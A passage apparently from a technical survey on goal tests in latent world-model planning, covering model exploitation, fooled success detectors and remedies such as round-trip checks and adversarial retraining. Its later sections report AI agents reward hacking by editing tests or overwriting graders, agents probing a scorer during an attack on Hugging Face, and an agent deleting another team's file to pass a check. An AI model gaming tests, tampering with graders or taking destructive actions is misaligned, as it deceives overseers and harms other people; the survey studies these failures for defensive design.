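With continuous latents, a predicted state will practically never equal the goal latent exactly, so the condition $z_H=z_g$ has to become $\lVert z_H-z_g\rVert\le\varepsilon$, which accepts every state within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. But a planner that also minimises effort will stop at the edge of the permitted region. With a tolerance of half a unit, the lowest-effort plan in the example stops at 9.5 and uses about 10% less effort. Any shortfall in execution then leaves the agent outside the region. The tolerance in the search should therefore be smaller than the one in the goal test,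 by at least the typical prediction error.

A goal may also leave parts of the state unspecified. Sokoban only requires the boxes to be in the right places, but the goal images also show the player, whom Agostinelli and Soltani placed next to a randomly chosen box. Since all the bits have to match, the search must bring the player to that spot too. A condition on the boxes alone would accept more plans, including shorter ones.

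### Plans that count on luck

When actions have random outcomes, the same plan may reach the goal on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by either of two actions. Walking over a plank costs 2 and succeeds in 20% of attempts. Otherwise the agent falls into a ditch and cannot get out. Taking the road costs 10 and succeeds in 90% of attempts. If a plan counts as a solution whenever it can reach the goal, both actions qualify, and the planner picks the plank because its cost is lower.

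Rybkin and colleagues observed a similar mistake in a simple lottery task. One target always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 20 with a probability of 65% and −40 otherwise, for an average of −1. CEM favored the second target because this method selects the best sampled outcomes, which include the lucky draws. The standard form of LatCo, which plans with a single average future, went to both targets about equally often. Only a version that tracks the spread of possible futures chose the safe target.

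Methods that learn from successful recordings have the same weakness. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied agents that learn which actions preceded a desired outcome and then repeat them. If the recorded agents chose the plank and the road equally often, the share of successful recordings that used the plank is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.9} = 18\%.$$

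An agent that copies the successes takes the plank 18% of the time and arrives in 77% of attempts, compared with 90% if it never took the plank. If the recorded agents had taken the plank nine times out of ten, two thirds of the successes would have used it, and the copying agent would arrive in only 43% of attempts. More recordings don't help, because selecting only successes removes the failures that would reveal the risk.

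Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an agent that copies in this way reliably achieves an outcome only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the odds of what happens after each action. The plank fails this condition because it holds in every successful recording but only one time in five in reality. They note that the final state of a trajectory usually fails the condition too. Diffuser fills in the states between start and goal with what tends to precede arrival, so when chance affects what happens, it could fill in lucky events as well. The mazes it was tested on would not reveal this problem because movement in them is predictable.

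The remedy is to maximise the probability of arrival. With $G$ for the set of goal states and $p_n(s)$ for the highest probability of reaching it from $s$ within $n$ steps, set $p_n(s)=1$ for states in $G$ and $p_0(s)=0$ for all others, and compute

$$p_n(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{n-1}(s').$$

For the two actions this gives 0.2 and 0.9, so the agent takes the road. If cost matters too, the planner can look for the lowest-cost plan among those that reach the goal with at least a required probability. Both methods need a model that predicts how likely each outcome is. A model such as LeWM, which predicts a single next latent, cannot do this.

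For agents that learn from recordings, Paster and colleagues propose ESPER. It groups recordings by what the agent did, ignoring what happened by chance, and labels each group with its average result. The agent then aims for a high average instead of a high single result. In the example, the plank would be labeled 0.2 and the road 0.9. On a gambling task where the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0, and an agent that aimed for a high single result scored −0.02. In Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 and the other agent 0.80.

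Whether the plank is a mistake depends on what happens after a failure. If the agent landed back at the start instead of in the ditch, it could try again until it succeeded. Repeating either action would then be certain to reach the goal eventually, at an average cost of $2/0.2 = 10$ for the plank and $10/0.9 \approx 11.1$ for the road, so the plank would be the better choice.

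## Plans that arrive only in the model's prediction

A planner checks both distance and arrival on predicted states, so a plan can satisfy either one through a wrong prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, found a case of this in a scene from the shooter game Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the far side of a room. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a model to predict the next latent and whether the player dies. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside the model, scoring it by how many steps it survived. In some rollouts the controller moved so that the monsters never fired. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it vanish, which no movement can do in the real game.

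Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The controller reached situations unlike those in the recordings, where the model's predictions were wrong. The controller also received the model's hidden state, the internal memory from which the model computes what happens next, and could learn which movements would change that memory so that the model predicted no fireballs.

Making the model less predictable reduced the effect. At each step the model gives probabilities for several possible next latents and draws one. At a low setting of a parameter called the temperature, it nearly always draws the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes rarer outcomes more frequent. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, and an agent acting at random survives for 210 on average.

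| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers that scored best in the model did worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller didn't need a trick to do well in the model, because the model never produced an outcome in which a monster fires. If the temperature is too high, the model's game becomes so hard that the controller learns less, and finding the best setting requires trials in the real game. Raising the temperature also requires a model that predicts several possible outcomes, which LeWM does not do.

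### Why the failure is hard to see from inside the model

The obvious safeguard is a score that flags a bad plan before the agent executes it. Tian and colleagues tested several such scores on problems that CEM had solved in some round, comparing later plans that still worked with those that no longer did. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen working one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

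| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted latent to the nearest recorded one | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the recorded range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The predicted cost is a weak sign of whether a plan will succeed, because the search has already lowered it for every plan it returns. In one PushT scene from *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), the plan with a predicted cost of 10.3 failed, while the plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 succeeded. Novelty scores look for predictions unlike anything in the recordings, but these predictions look ordinary. All but one of the failing plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image is. The model predicts a normal view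 of the goal, but the planned actions would not produce it.

One remedy suggested by the last two rows of the table is to keep actions within the recorded range. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 52%. Among the problems where CEM found a working plan in some round, the share where it later lost that plan fell from 52% to 37%. On Cube, that share stayed at 16% and success fell slightly, from 64% to 61%. Only 3% of actions there were out of range before the limit, and the failing plans combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. In TwoRoom, the limit reduced the share to nearly zero, but success fell from 77% to 70% because CEM found a working plan for only about 71% of the problems, down from 83%.

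With a simulator, a designer can measure the error directly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) defines the model-simulator gap as a plan's true cost minus its predicted cost. On PointMaze with DINO-WM, the gap grew throughout a gradient-based search and stayed close to zero with CEM. This is weak evidence that CEM is safe in general, because CEM also lost no solved problems on PointMaze in the tests by Tian's group.

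### Reading the actions back

Even when the predicted images look normal, a designer can check whether they fit the planned actions. An inverse dynamics model takes two consecutive states and estimates the action that led from one to the other. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) applies such a model to each predicted transition and adds the difference between the estimated and planned actions to the planning cost. Suppose a plan contains a push of size 4, but the world model predicts the movement that a push of size 2 causes in the recordings. The inverse model estimates a push of size 2, and the mismatch raises the plan's cost. In tests with four world models and six tasks, adding this term improved planning throughout.

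The models that Tian and colleagues studied predict only one latent for each block of five actions, which limits how much a network can recover about the actions from the latents. A dot that moves right twice and then up three times ends in the same place as one that moves up three times and then right twice. The latents before and after the block are the same for both paths, so they don't reveal the order of the moves. In open space, they determine the sum of the five moves. On TwoRoom, a network that saw only these two latents explained 96% of the variation in the sums but none of the variation in the individual actions. A network with more than twenty times as many parameters hardly did better.

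Comparing single actions anyway would penalise good plans. Let $a$ be the planned block of $k$ actions, $\tilde g$ the actions that the network reads back, and $s$ the sum of a block. The squared mismatch splits into two parts,

$$\lVert\tilde g-a\rVert^2=\frac1k\bigl(s(\tilde g)-s(a)\bigr)^2+\lVert\tilde g^{\perp}-a^{\perp}\rVert^2,$$

where $\perp$ means that each action has the block's average subtracted. (The formula is for actions with one dimension; with more, the dimensions add up.) The network can't know the second part, so its best guess is usually five equal actions.

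If a planned block is 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the model correctly predicts a movement of 5, the network reads back five actions of 1. The mismatch is $4+0+0+1+1=6$, although the plan is sound. If the block is five 2s, and the model wrongly predicts the same movement of 5, the network again reads back five 1s, but the mismatch is only 5, so the good plan gets the higher penalty. If the check compares sums instead, the good plan has a mismatch of 0 and the bad one a mismatch of $10-5=5$.

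Tian and colleagues therefore compare only the sums, in what they call the round-trip check. With $\hat c$ for the usual predicted cost and $r$ for the squared mismatch of the sums, averaged over the blocks, the new cost is

$$\tilde c = \hat c + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r.$$

The two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations over the current candidates, so the penalty keeps its influence when the scale of the cost changes. The weight $\beta$ is the only setting to tune, and the researchers chose it using about 50 separate problems per task. The table shows the success of a single plan without replanning.

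| Task, model and planner | Alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM, CEM | 39% | 76% |
| Wall, DINO-WM, MPPI | 24% | 55% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM, CEM | 71% | 75% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM, MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| Cube, LeWM, CEM | 64% | 79% |
| Cube, LeWM, MPPI | 62% | 72% |
| Reacher, LeWM, CEM | 37% | 41% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM, CEM | 77% | 81% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM, MPPI | 86% | 80% |
| PushT, LeWM, CEM | 82% | 81% |
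| PushT, JEPA-WM, CEM | 67% | 52% |
| PushT, DINO-WM, CEM | 92% | 88% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM, CEM | 100% | 92% |

The seven planners at the top are those that lost at least 14% of the problems they had solved. All seven improved, five of them significantly. Of the other six, five scored lower and none improved significantly, presumably because the penalty mostly disturbs the ranking when there are few errors to correct. Before adding the check, a designer should test the planner on about 50 problems by executing the plan after every round, as described earlier.

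The check's network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, on the same recordings as the world model, and the check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time. With replanning, it raised success on Cube from 70% to 81% but made almost no difference on Wall, where the released evaluation stops each search early.

The method assumes that the actions in a block can be added together. On Reacher, where the actions are joint torques whose effect depends on how the arm is already moving, the gain was small. The check also misses any error in which the predicted movement fits the actions, and it can't correct a misleading distance. Even on Wall, a longer search partly got around the check, and success with it fell from 76% to 65% when the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30.

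*FICReg* applies the same idea during the world model's training. A frozen inverse dynamics model evaluates the world model's predictions, so the planner's cost function needs no extra term.

### Penalising disagreement between models

Another common safeguard is to train several models on the same data and penalise plans on which their predictions differ. The predictions should be similar where the recordings are dense, but elsewhere each model extrapolates differently.

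Measuring the spread of the models' predictions detects only errors that the models do not share. If model $i$ predicts the true outcome plus a common error $b$ and an individual error $e_i$, the spread depends only on the $e_i$, because $b$ shifts all the predictions equally. Tian and colleagues tried the method on Wall with the released model and four retrained copies, using the same 148 problems as for the other remedies.

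| Remedy on Wall (CEM, DINO-WM, no replanning) | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Actions limited to the recorded range | 52% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Inverse model, single actions | 64% |
| Inverse model, sums (round-trip check) | 76% |
| World model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

Disagreement helped, but significantly less than the round-trip check. The retrained copies probably learned much the same mistake from the wrong positions in the Wall data. The method also takes more computation, because every candidate plan has to be rolled out in all five models.

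*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, by Kwon, Delavari and Nam, describes a prediction error that all members of an ensemble shared in a driving simulator. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the model's state whether an obstacle was present. Its AUROC was 0.85 on states computed from real observations, but on imagined states it fell steadily to 0.71 after 15 steps, so the obstacle was disappearing from the prediction. The ensemble's disagreement did not reveal this, scoring 0.52 as an indicator of obstacles. The car avoided no obstacles unless the researchers supplied their coordinates. This is a case study with a single training run, and it measures whether disagreement signals an obstacle, not whether it signals a failing plan.

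Using an ensemble also did not prevent the gradient-based planner from failing on the half-cheetah in the tests by Boney and colleagues, even though the method spread each rollout across the ensemble's members.

### Keeping plans close to recorded behaviour

Boney's group instead penalised plans that look unlike past experience. They trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove random noise added to recorded stretches of states and actions. The network leaves a familiar stretch almost unchanged and moves an unfamiliar one towards the recorded data. The penalty is the squared size of that correction, $\lVert g(x)-x\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the network and $x$ is a short stretch of the plan.

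In the chemical reactor, the unpenalised plan had exceeded the pressure limit. The penalised plan reached the new production rate in about ten hours, much faster than the hand-designed controllers, and the simulated reactor stayed close to the model's prediction. On the half-cheetah, the gradient-based planner went from complete failure to an average return of 12,796. CEM improved from 10,955 to 12,967, but results varied by about 3,000 between episodes, so that gain is less certain.

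For small noise, the correction $g(x)-x$ is proportional to the gradient of the log probability of the data, so it measures slope rather than rarity. The gradient is zero at a peak, but also at the bottom of a valley between two peaks. If the recorded agents passed an obstacle equally often on the left and on the right, a path exactly through the middle could in principle receive no penalty.

A larger drawback is that the penalty discourages anything new. When Boney and colleagues used it while an agent was still learning, the half-cheetah learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. It never matched the level that the ensemble method reached after 300 episodes. The researchers attribute at least part of this to a lack of exploration. A planner with a fixed set of recordings has a similar problem, because the penalty also treats a good route as unfamiliar if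 no recording contains it.

Bansal and colleagues use a looser restriction in LePlanner. They fit a probability density to recorded blocks of actions, given the latents that came before them, and compute a score $q$ that rises as a block becomes less likely. With $q_{95}$ for the value that 95% of recorded blocks stay below, each planned block adds

$$\max(0,\;q-q_{95})^2$$

to the training loss. A block within the usual range adds nothing, so the network is free to choose any of the ordinary actions and does not have to copy a demonstration. The penalty applies only while the network is training, and nothing checks the finished plans when the agent uses them. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that thin data can still keep the network from discovering valid plans.

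### Retraining the model

All of these methods leave the world model's errors in place and steer the planner away from them. Agrawal and colleagues used two ways of training the model further to try to remove the errors.

Online retraining trains the model on the planner's own mistakes. The planner makes a plan by gradient descent, a simulator executes it, and the planned actions and the true states go into the training data. The model then trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats. The method needs a simulator or many real trials.

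Adversarial retraining needs only the original recordings. For each recorded step, it looks for the small change to the latent and the action that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome in spite of it:

$$\min_P\; \mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\lVert P(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

Every entry of $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ has to stay within a fixed limit. A single gradient step finds a good enough change, so the method can process large datasets.

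| Task (DINO-WM, with replanning) | Gradient-based planner | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Online retraining, which uses the planner's own trajectories, made no difference on two of three tasks. It should have helped if the planner failed only because it reached unfamiliar states. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the shape of the cost matters more. In their plot of the cost around a PushT plan, adversarial retraining removed many local minima, while online retraining barely changed the cost. On PointMaze, only adversarial retraining narrowed the gap between true and predicted cost.

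These results apply to gradient-based planners, which depend on smooth slopes. They don't show that online retraining would fail with CEM. The retrained model lets gradient descent match or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time, which is useful to a designer who needs speed.

Adversarial retraining adds two limits to tune, and performance drops if they are too large. Judging by the formula, this is probably because the model has to predict the same outcome even when the action has changed, so a large limit trains it to mostly ignore the action.

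### A second description of the goal

Pham and Bera keep the model and add a second check that the plan reaches the goal. Their planner, Latent Energy Action Planning (LEAP), uses a small decoder that turns a predicted latent into physical quantities such as positions. The cost is the usual latent distance plus ten times the squared difference between the decoded quantities and those of the goal, averaged over the last two predictions. A plan that ends close to the goal in latent distance but decodes to the wrong position now has a high cost.

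Across PushT, Cube, Reacher and TwoRoom, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of episodes and the standard CEM planner in 77.5%. Most of that difference comes from LEAP's gradient-based search and its starting plan, which is proposed by a network trained on expert actions, rather than from the second description. In a separate test with 50 episodes per task, LEAP succeeded in 91.0% of episodes with those two parts and latent distance alone as the cost. Adding the second description raised success to 96.5%, a difference of 11 episodes in 200.

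Even this gain may be an overestimate, because Pham and Bera chose the weight of 10 on the same kind of 50-episode test. With weights of 1 and 3, average success fell below 91.0%, mainly because success on Reacher dropped from 86% to 68%. A simpler term, which only penalises decoded movement at the end of the plan and needs no second description of the goal, reached 94.5% at its best weight.

LEAP needs training images with known physical states, and someone must specify the goal as both an image and numbers. Its two tests use the same predicted latent, so they can disagree when the latent distance is misleading, but not when the prediction itself is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a cube lands on its target, the predicted latent is close to the goal's and the decoder outputs the target position, so both parts of the cost are near zero.

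## Goal tests that can be passed without reaching the goal

A planner that must return a plan that reaches the goal needs a test for whether a plan does so. Let $G$ be the set of states that the designer would accept as the goal, and $T$ the set of states that pass the goal test. The planner returns the lowest-cost plan that ends in $T$. If $T$ includes a state outside $G$ that can be reached at lower cost than any state in $G$ that passes the test, the planner returns a plan that passes without reaching the goal, even when the model predicts every outcome correctly.

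When few candidate plans reach the goal, even a test that rarely errs can accept mostly wrong plans. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 reaches the goal, and the test wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the others. In a CEM search with 9,000 candidates, about one plan reaches the goal and the test wrongly accepts about nine others. About 90% of the accepted plans are therefore wrong, although the test classifies 99.9% of all candidates correctly.

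An error in a goal test does no harm if the agent can't reach the state that triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders for language models, gives reachability as the condition for a systematic false positive to be exploitable. In one study it summarises, a language model was trained against a judge of maths answers. The trigger was very easy to reach, since 88% of the judge's false positives were empty answers, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs.

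### What the camera cannot show

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that fooled the people judging it. It was trained with the method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent learns to maximise it. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

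The mistake happens because all points along one line of sight land on the same pixel. A point at a sideways position $X$ and a distance $Z$ from the lens appears in the image at $fX/Z$, where $f$ is a constant of the lens. Apparent size gives only a weak clue to depth. If the object is a metre from the camera, a hand 10 cm in front of it looks about 11% larger than a hand right beside it.

If two states produce exactly the same image, they also produce the same latent, and training cannot teach an encoder or a classifier to tell them apart. The designer has to add information, for example with a second camera at the side or a force sensor in the gripper. The agent can also test the result by acting. For example, if it lifts the gripper and the object stays on the table, it was not holding the object.

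A poor view can also make a planner miss its goal. *CLAW* (2026), which plans towards goal images, did best among the compared methods on four of six robot tasks but worse on two button-pressing tasks. The paper hypothesizes that the camera sees only part of the goal region and that its fixed viewpoint makes vertical movement hard to estimate.

### What a goal image leaves out

An image of the goal includes everything in view, whether or not the task depends on it, but leaves out speed, force and how firm a grip is. A distance between whole images also doesn't take into account which object matters.

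Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured how much the arm and the object each contribute to the JEPA-WM planner's distance to the goal. They placed the two independently in nine Meta-World tasks. Moving only the hand by 5 cm gave a distance 2.6 to 14 times as large as leaving only the object off target by the task's success threshold. So a goal test loose enough to pass with the hand 5 cm out of place will also pass with the object slightly outside the permitted region. A linear readout could recover the object's position from the features, but that position had little influence on the distance.

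With exact simulator dynamics, the planner solved none of 72 episodes when its target was the final goal image. It solved 65 with the same cost when its target was a frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration. Over so few steps, matching the demonstrator's arm movements tends to move the object as well.

The arm doesn't dominate in every task. In PushT, the agent is a small circle and the block is large. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Spoofing the Latent State* that shifting the block by one pixel has about three times the effect in LeWM's latent space as shifting the agent by the same amount. However, the latent distance levels off as the block moves away from its target. At 32 pixels, it is already 88% of the distance between unrelated scenes, so it can show when the block is near its target but is a poor measure of progress from farther away. They also show that imperceptible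 changes to the goal image can send the planner to a different goal.

A designer with a simulator can run the same kind of check before planning by starting from the goal scene, changing one thing at a time, and computing the image distance. If moving the arm changes the distance more than moving the object does, image distance is a poor goal test for that task.

Another option is to specify only the parts of the goal that matter. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) trains a network that turns a target pose into a goal latent, so the designer doesn't have to supply a complete observation of the goal. At its best settings, the planner succeeded about as often with this latent as with a full observation. On Cube, the target pose doesn't specify the arm's position, and the network also needed the current latent as input. Without it, success fell by up to 10 percentage points.

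### Learned success detectors

A classifier trained on examples of success can learn to ignore irrelevant parts of the scene, but it may also ignore relevant ones. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used Robometer, a reward model that scores a video of the robot against a written instruction. Robometer's scores barely distinguished opening the middle drawer from opening the one above it.

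| Training signal | Change in success | Change in failures with the wrong drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. A designer who looked only at the success rate would have seen an improvement. The usual accuracy check would also have looked good, because the probability that Robometer scores a random success above a random failure was 0.85. But most failures were clumsy attempts that it could easily recognise. Wrong-drawer runs made up only 17% of the failures, and against those the probability was 0.54, close to chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

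$$0.17\times0.54 + 0.83\times0.91 \approx 0.85.$$

Luo and colleagues explain the training result with a formula for policies that maximise reward but pay a penalty for moving away from their initial behaviour. Let $p_0(c)$ be the initial share of runs with outcome $c$, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The new share is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb E[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb E[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

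With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all runs. The average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 for all runs, so both outcomes became more common and the clumsy attempts became less common.

Before training, a designer can check the goal test by running the initial policy, labeling the outcomes, scoring every run, and comparing the average score of the wrong-object runs with that of the runs they could replace. This check was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. A planner needs a stricter check because it picks the candidate with the best score. If one false arrival scores above every true arrival, the planner will pick the wrong candidate, even if false arrivals score badly on average.

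The same reward model performs poorly as a plain goal test. Its published training recipe ends an episode once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a set of drawer runs, this rule accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

Re-rendering removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each run, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting place and renders the images again for Robometer to score. A run that opened only the upper drawer then looks like a run that opened nothing. This needs a simulator during training, but the improvement carried over to a real robot. The resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the ordinary images.

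General-purpose models have similar weaknesses when used as judges. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that vision-language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly because the robot learned behaviour that raised their progress scores without solving the task. The models often made errors when objects were only partly in view or when a near miss looked like completion. The paper's own specialised model more often failed by giving rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. That kind of failure is better for a goal test, because the planner then reports that it found no plan.

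### Adding the policy's own states as negatives

A classifier's errors depend on which failures are in its training data. A common method is to train the classifier once, with images of success as positive examples and states from random behaviour as negative ones. A policy trained to satisfy the classifier can reach states that resemble neither group, and the classifier may accept some of them as successes.

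In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) keep retraining the classifier as the policy changes. Their method, VICE, repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy and collect the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the examples of success from these states.
3. Update the policy to make the classifier's event more likely.

It may seem odd to use a policy's states as negatives when some of them may be real successes. Suppose a state appears with density $p$ among the success examples and density $\pi$ among the policy's states. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier gives it the value

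$$D = \frac{p}{p+\pi}.$$

For a false arrival, $p$ is close to zero, so $D$ drops towards zero once the policy starts going there. At the true goal, $D=0.5$ if the policy visits states as often as they occur in the examples, so true arrival still scores higher.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. Its final distance from the goal was 2.71 with the fixed classifier and 0.64 with VICE. A simulated arm left a cylinder at a distance of 0.25 from its target with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. These final distances are averages of five runs. Both methods worked fairly well in a simple maze.

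VICE corrects a false positive only after the policy has found it, and it can't distinguish two states that look identical to the camera. The equivalent for a planner is to execute its plans, check by some other means whether they reached the goal, and add the states the classifier wrongly accepted as goals to its training data as negative examples.

### When the agent can change the test

The dot in TwoRoom can't alter its goal image or encoder, but a robot arm may be able to cover its camera lens, and a software agent may have access to the files that determine whether it has succeeded.

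A language-model agent told to make a program's tests pass has a goal-reaching objective with a weak goal test. The programmer wants a working program, but the goal test accepts any version of the files for which the tests report success. That includes a program that handles only the tested inputs and, if the agent can edit the tests, one whose tests no longer check anything. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) measures this kind of reward hacking by planting detectable loopholes in terminal and coding tasks.

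In these agents, a trained network writes each command, whereas a planner searches an explicit learned model and ranks thousands of predicted outcomes by cost. A designer therefore can't use the agents' cheating rates to estimate how often a latent planner will pass its test without reaching the goal. Both do share a risk that depends on the objective, the test and the available actions. If a state outside the goal passes the test and is easier to reach than the goal, any method that is good at passing the test may end up there.

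The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates in the table come from the tracker's front page and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
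|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks and the instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found an average pass rate of 41.5% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, but the models solved only 26.1% without cheating. Counting every pass as a solution would have overstated their ability by more than half.

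Models that can change a test do not always learn to do so. In another study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, eight models trained with a grader that they could overwrite, and only two learned to exploit it without having seen examples. According to the synthesis, models learn such behaviour most readily when honest success is rare.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a much more serious case, in which about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible.

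A weak goal test is most harmful when the task is impossible. A search with a correct test would report that it found no plan, but if the test also accepts states where the goal hasn't been reached, any plan the search finds will be a false solution. A designer should therefore prevent the agent from tampering with the test and accept a report of failure as a valid result.

### A bare goal or a richer cost

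The main advantage of a goal objective is that the designer has only one test to get right. The designer doesn't have to set a weight between effort and distance, and the loops and early stops that weighted costs produced in earlier sections don't count as solutions. Failures are also easier to see, because either the search returns no plan or someone can inspect the final state and find that the goal has not been reached. With a cost that sums ten terms, a bad compromise may look like reasonable behaviour.

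A goal that specifies only the end result places no limits on how an agent reaches it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent from the Gray Swan tests that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This freed the space, so a test that checked only for free space would have passed the agent.

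In a milder example from the drawer experiments, training on the simulator's correct record of completion raised the share of runs that opened the upper drawer by 5.0 percentage points. About 3.4 of those points came from runs that also opened the middle drawer, as instructed. The 5.0-point estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.6 to 9.6, but nothing in the training signal discouraged opening both drawers.

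Adding penalties for side effects brings back the need to choose weights. Suppose a robot can stand still, knock over a vase on its way to the goal, or reach the goal by going around the vase. Let the cost be effort plus a penalty $A$ for not arriving and a penalty $V$ for knocking over the vase.

| Plan | Effort | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | $A$ |
| Through the vase | 20 | $20+V$ |
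| Around the vase | 30 | 30 |

Going around is best only if $A>30$ and $V>10$. If the distances triple, the efforts become 60 and 90, so $A$ has to exceed 90 and $V$ has to exceed 30. Very large weights work at both distances, but their relative size still matters. If the vase blocks the only route, a robot with $A=1{,}000$ and $V=500$ will knock it over.

Richer costs remain the natural choice for tasks with no end point, such as balancing, and for tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as giving a comfortable ride. For tasks with a definite end, the goal is a better starting point, with separate limits on what may happen along the way.

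### Combining arrival, safety limits and effort

Let $e(a_t)$ be the effort of an action, $g$ the score that the goal test gives to the last state, and $\theta$ the lowest score that counts as arrival. Each $h_i$ measures something that must stay within a limit $b_i$, such as speed or the distance that another object has moved. The planning problem is then

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e(a_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_{t+1}=P(z_t,a_t),\quad g(z_H)\ge\theta,\quad h_i(z_t)\le b_i \;\text{ for all } i,t.$$

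In the example, the planner takes a detour of any length around the vase, provided the detour fits within its horizon. If the vase blocks the only route, the planner finds no plan, and a person can decide whether reaching the goal is worth breaking the vase. A CEM planner can keep the earlier ranking of arrival before effort and place every candidate that exceeds a limit below all those within the limits. It too returns no plan if even the best candidate exceeds a limit.

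A plan has to reach its goal at least once and stay safe at every step. Fu and colleagues also distinguish events that should happen at least once from events that should happen throughout. Choosing the wrong objective can reduce precision. When a simulated arm threw a block at a target, the block came within 0.25 of the target under the at-least-once objective and within 0.36 under an objective that rewarded closeness at every step, although the results varied widely between runs.

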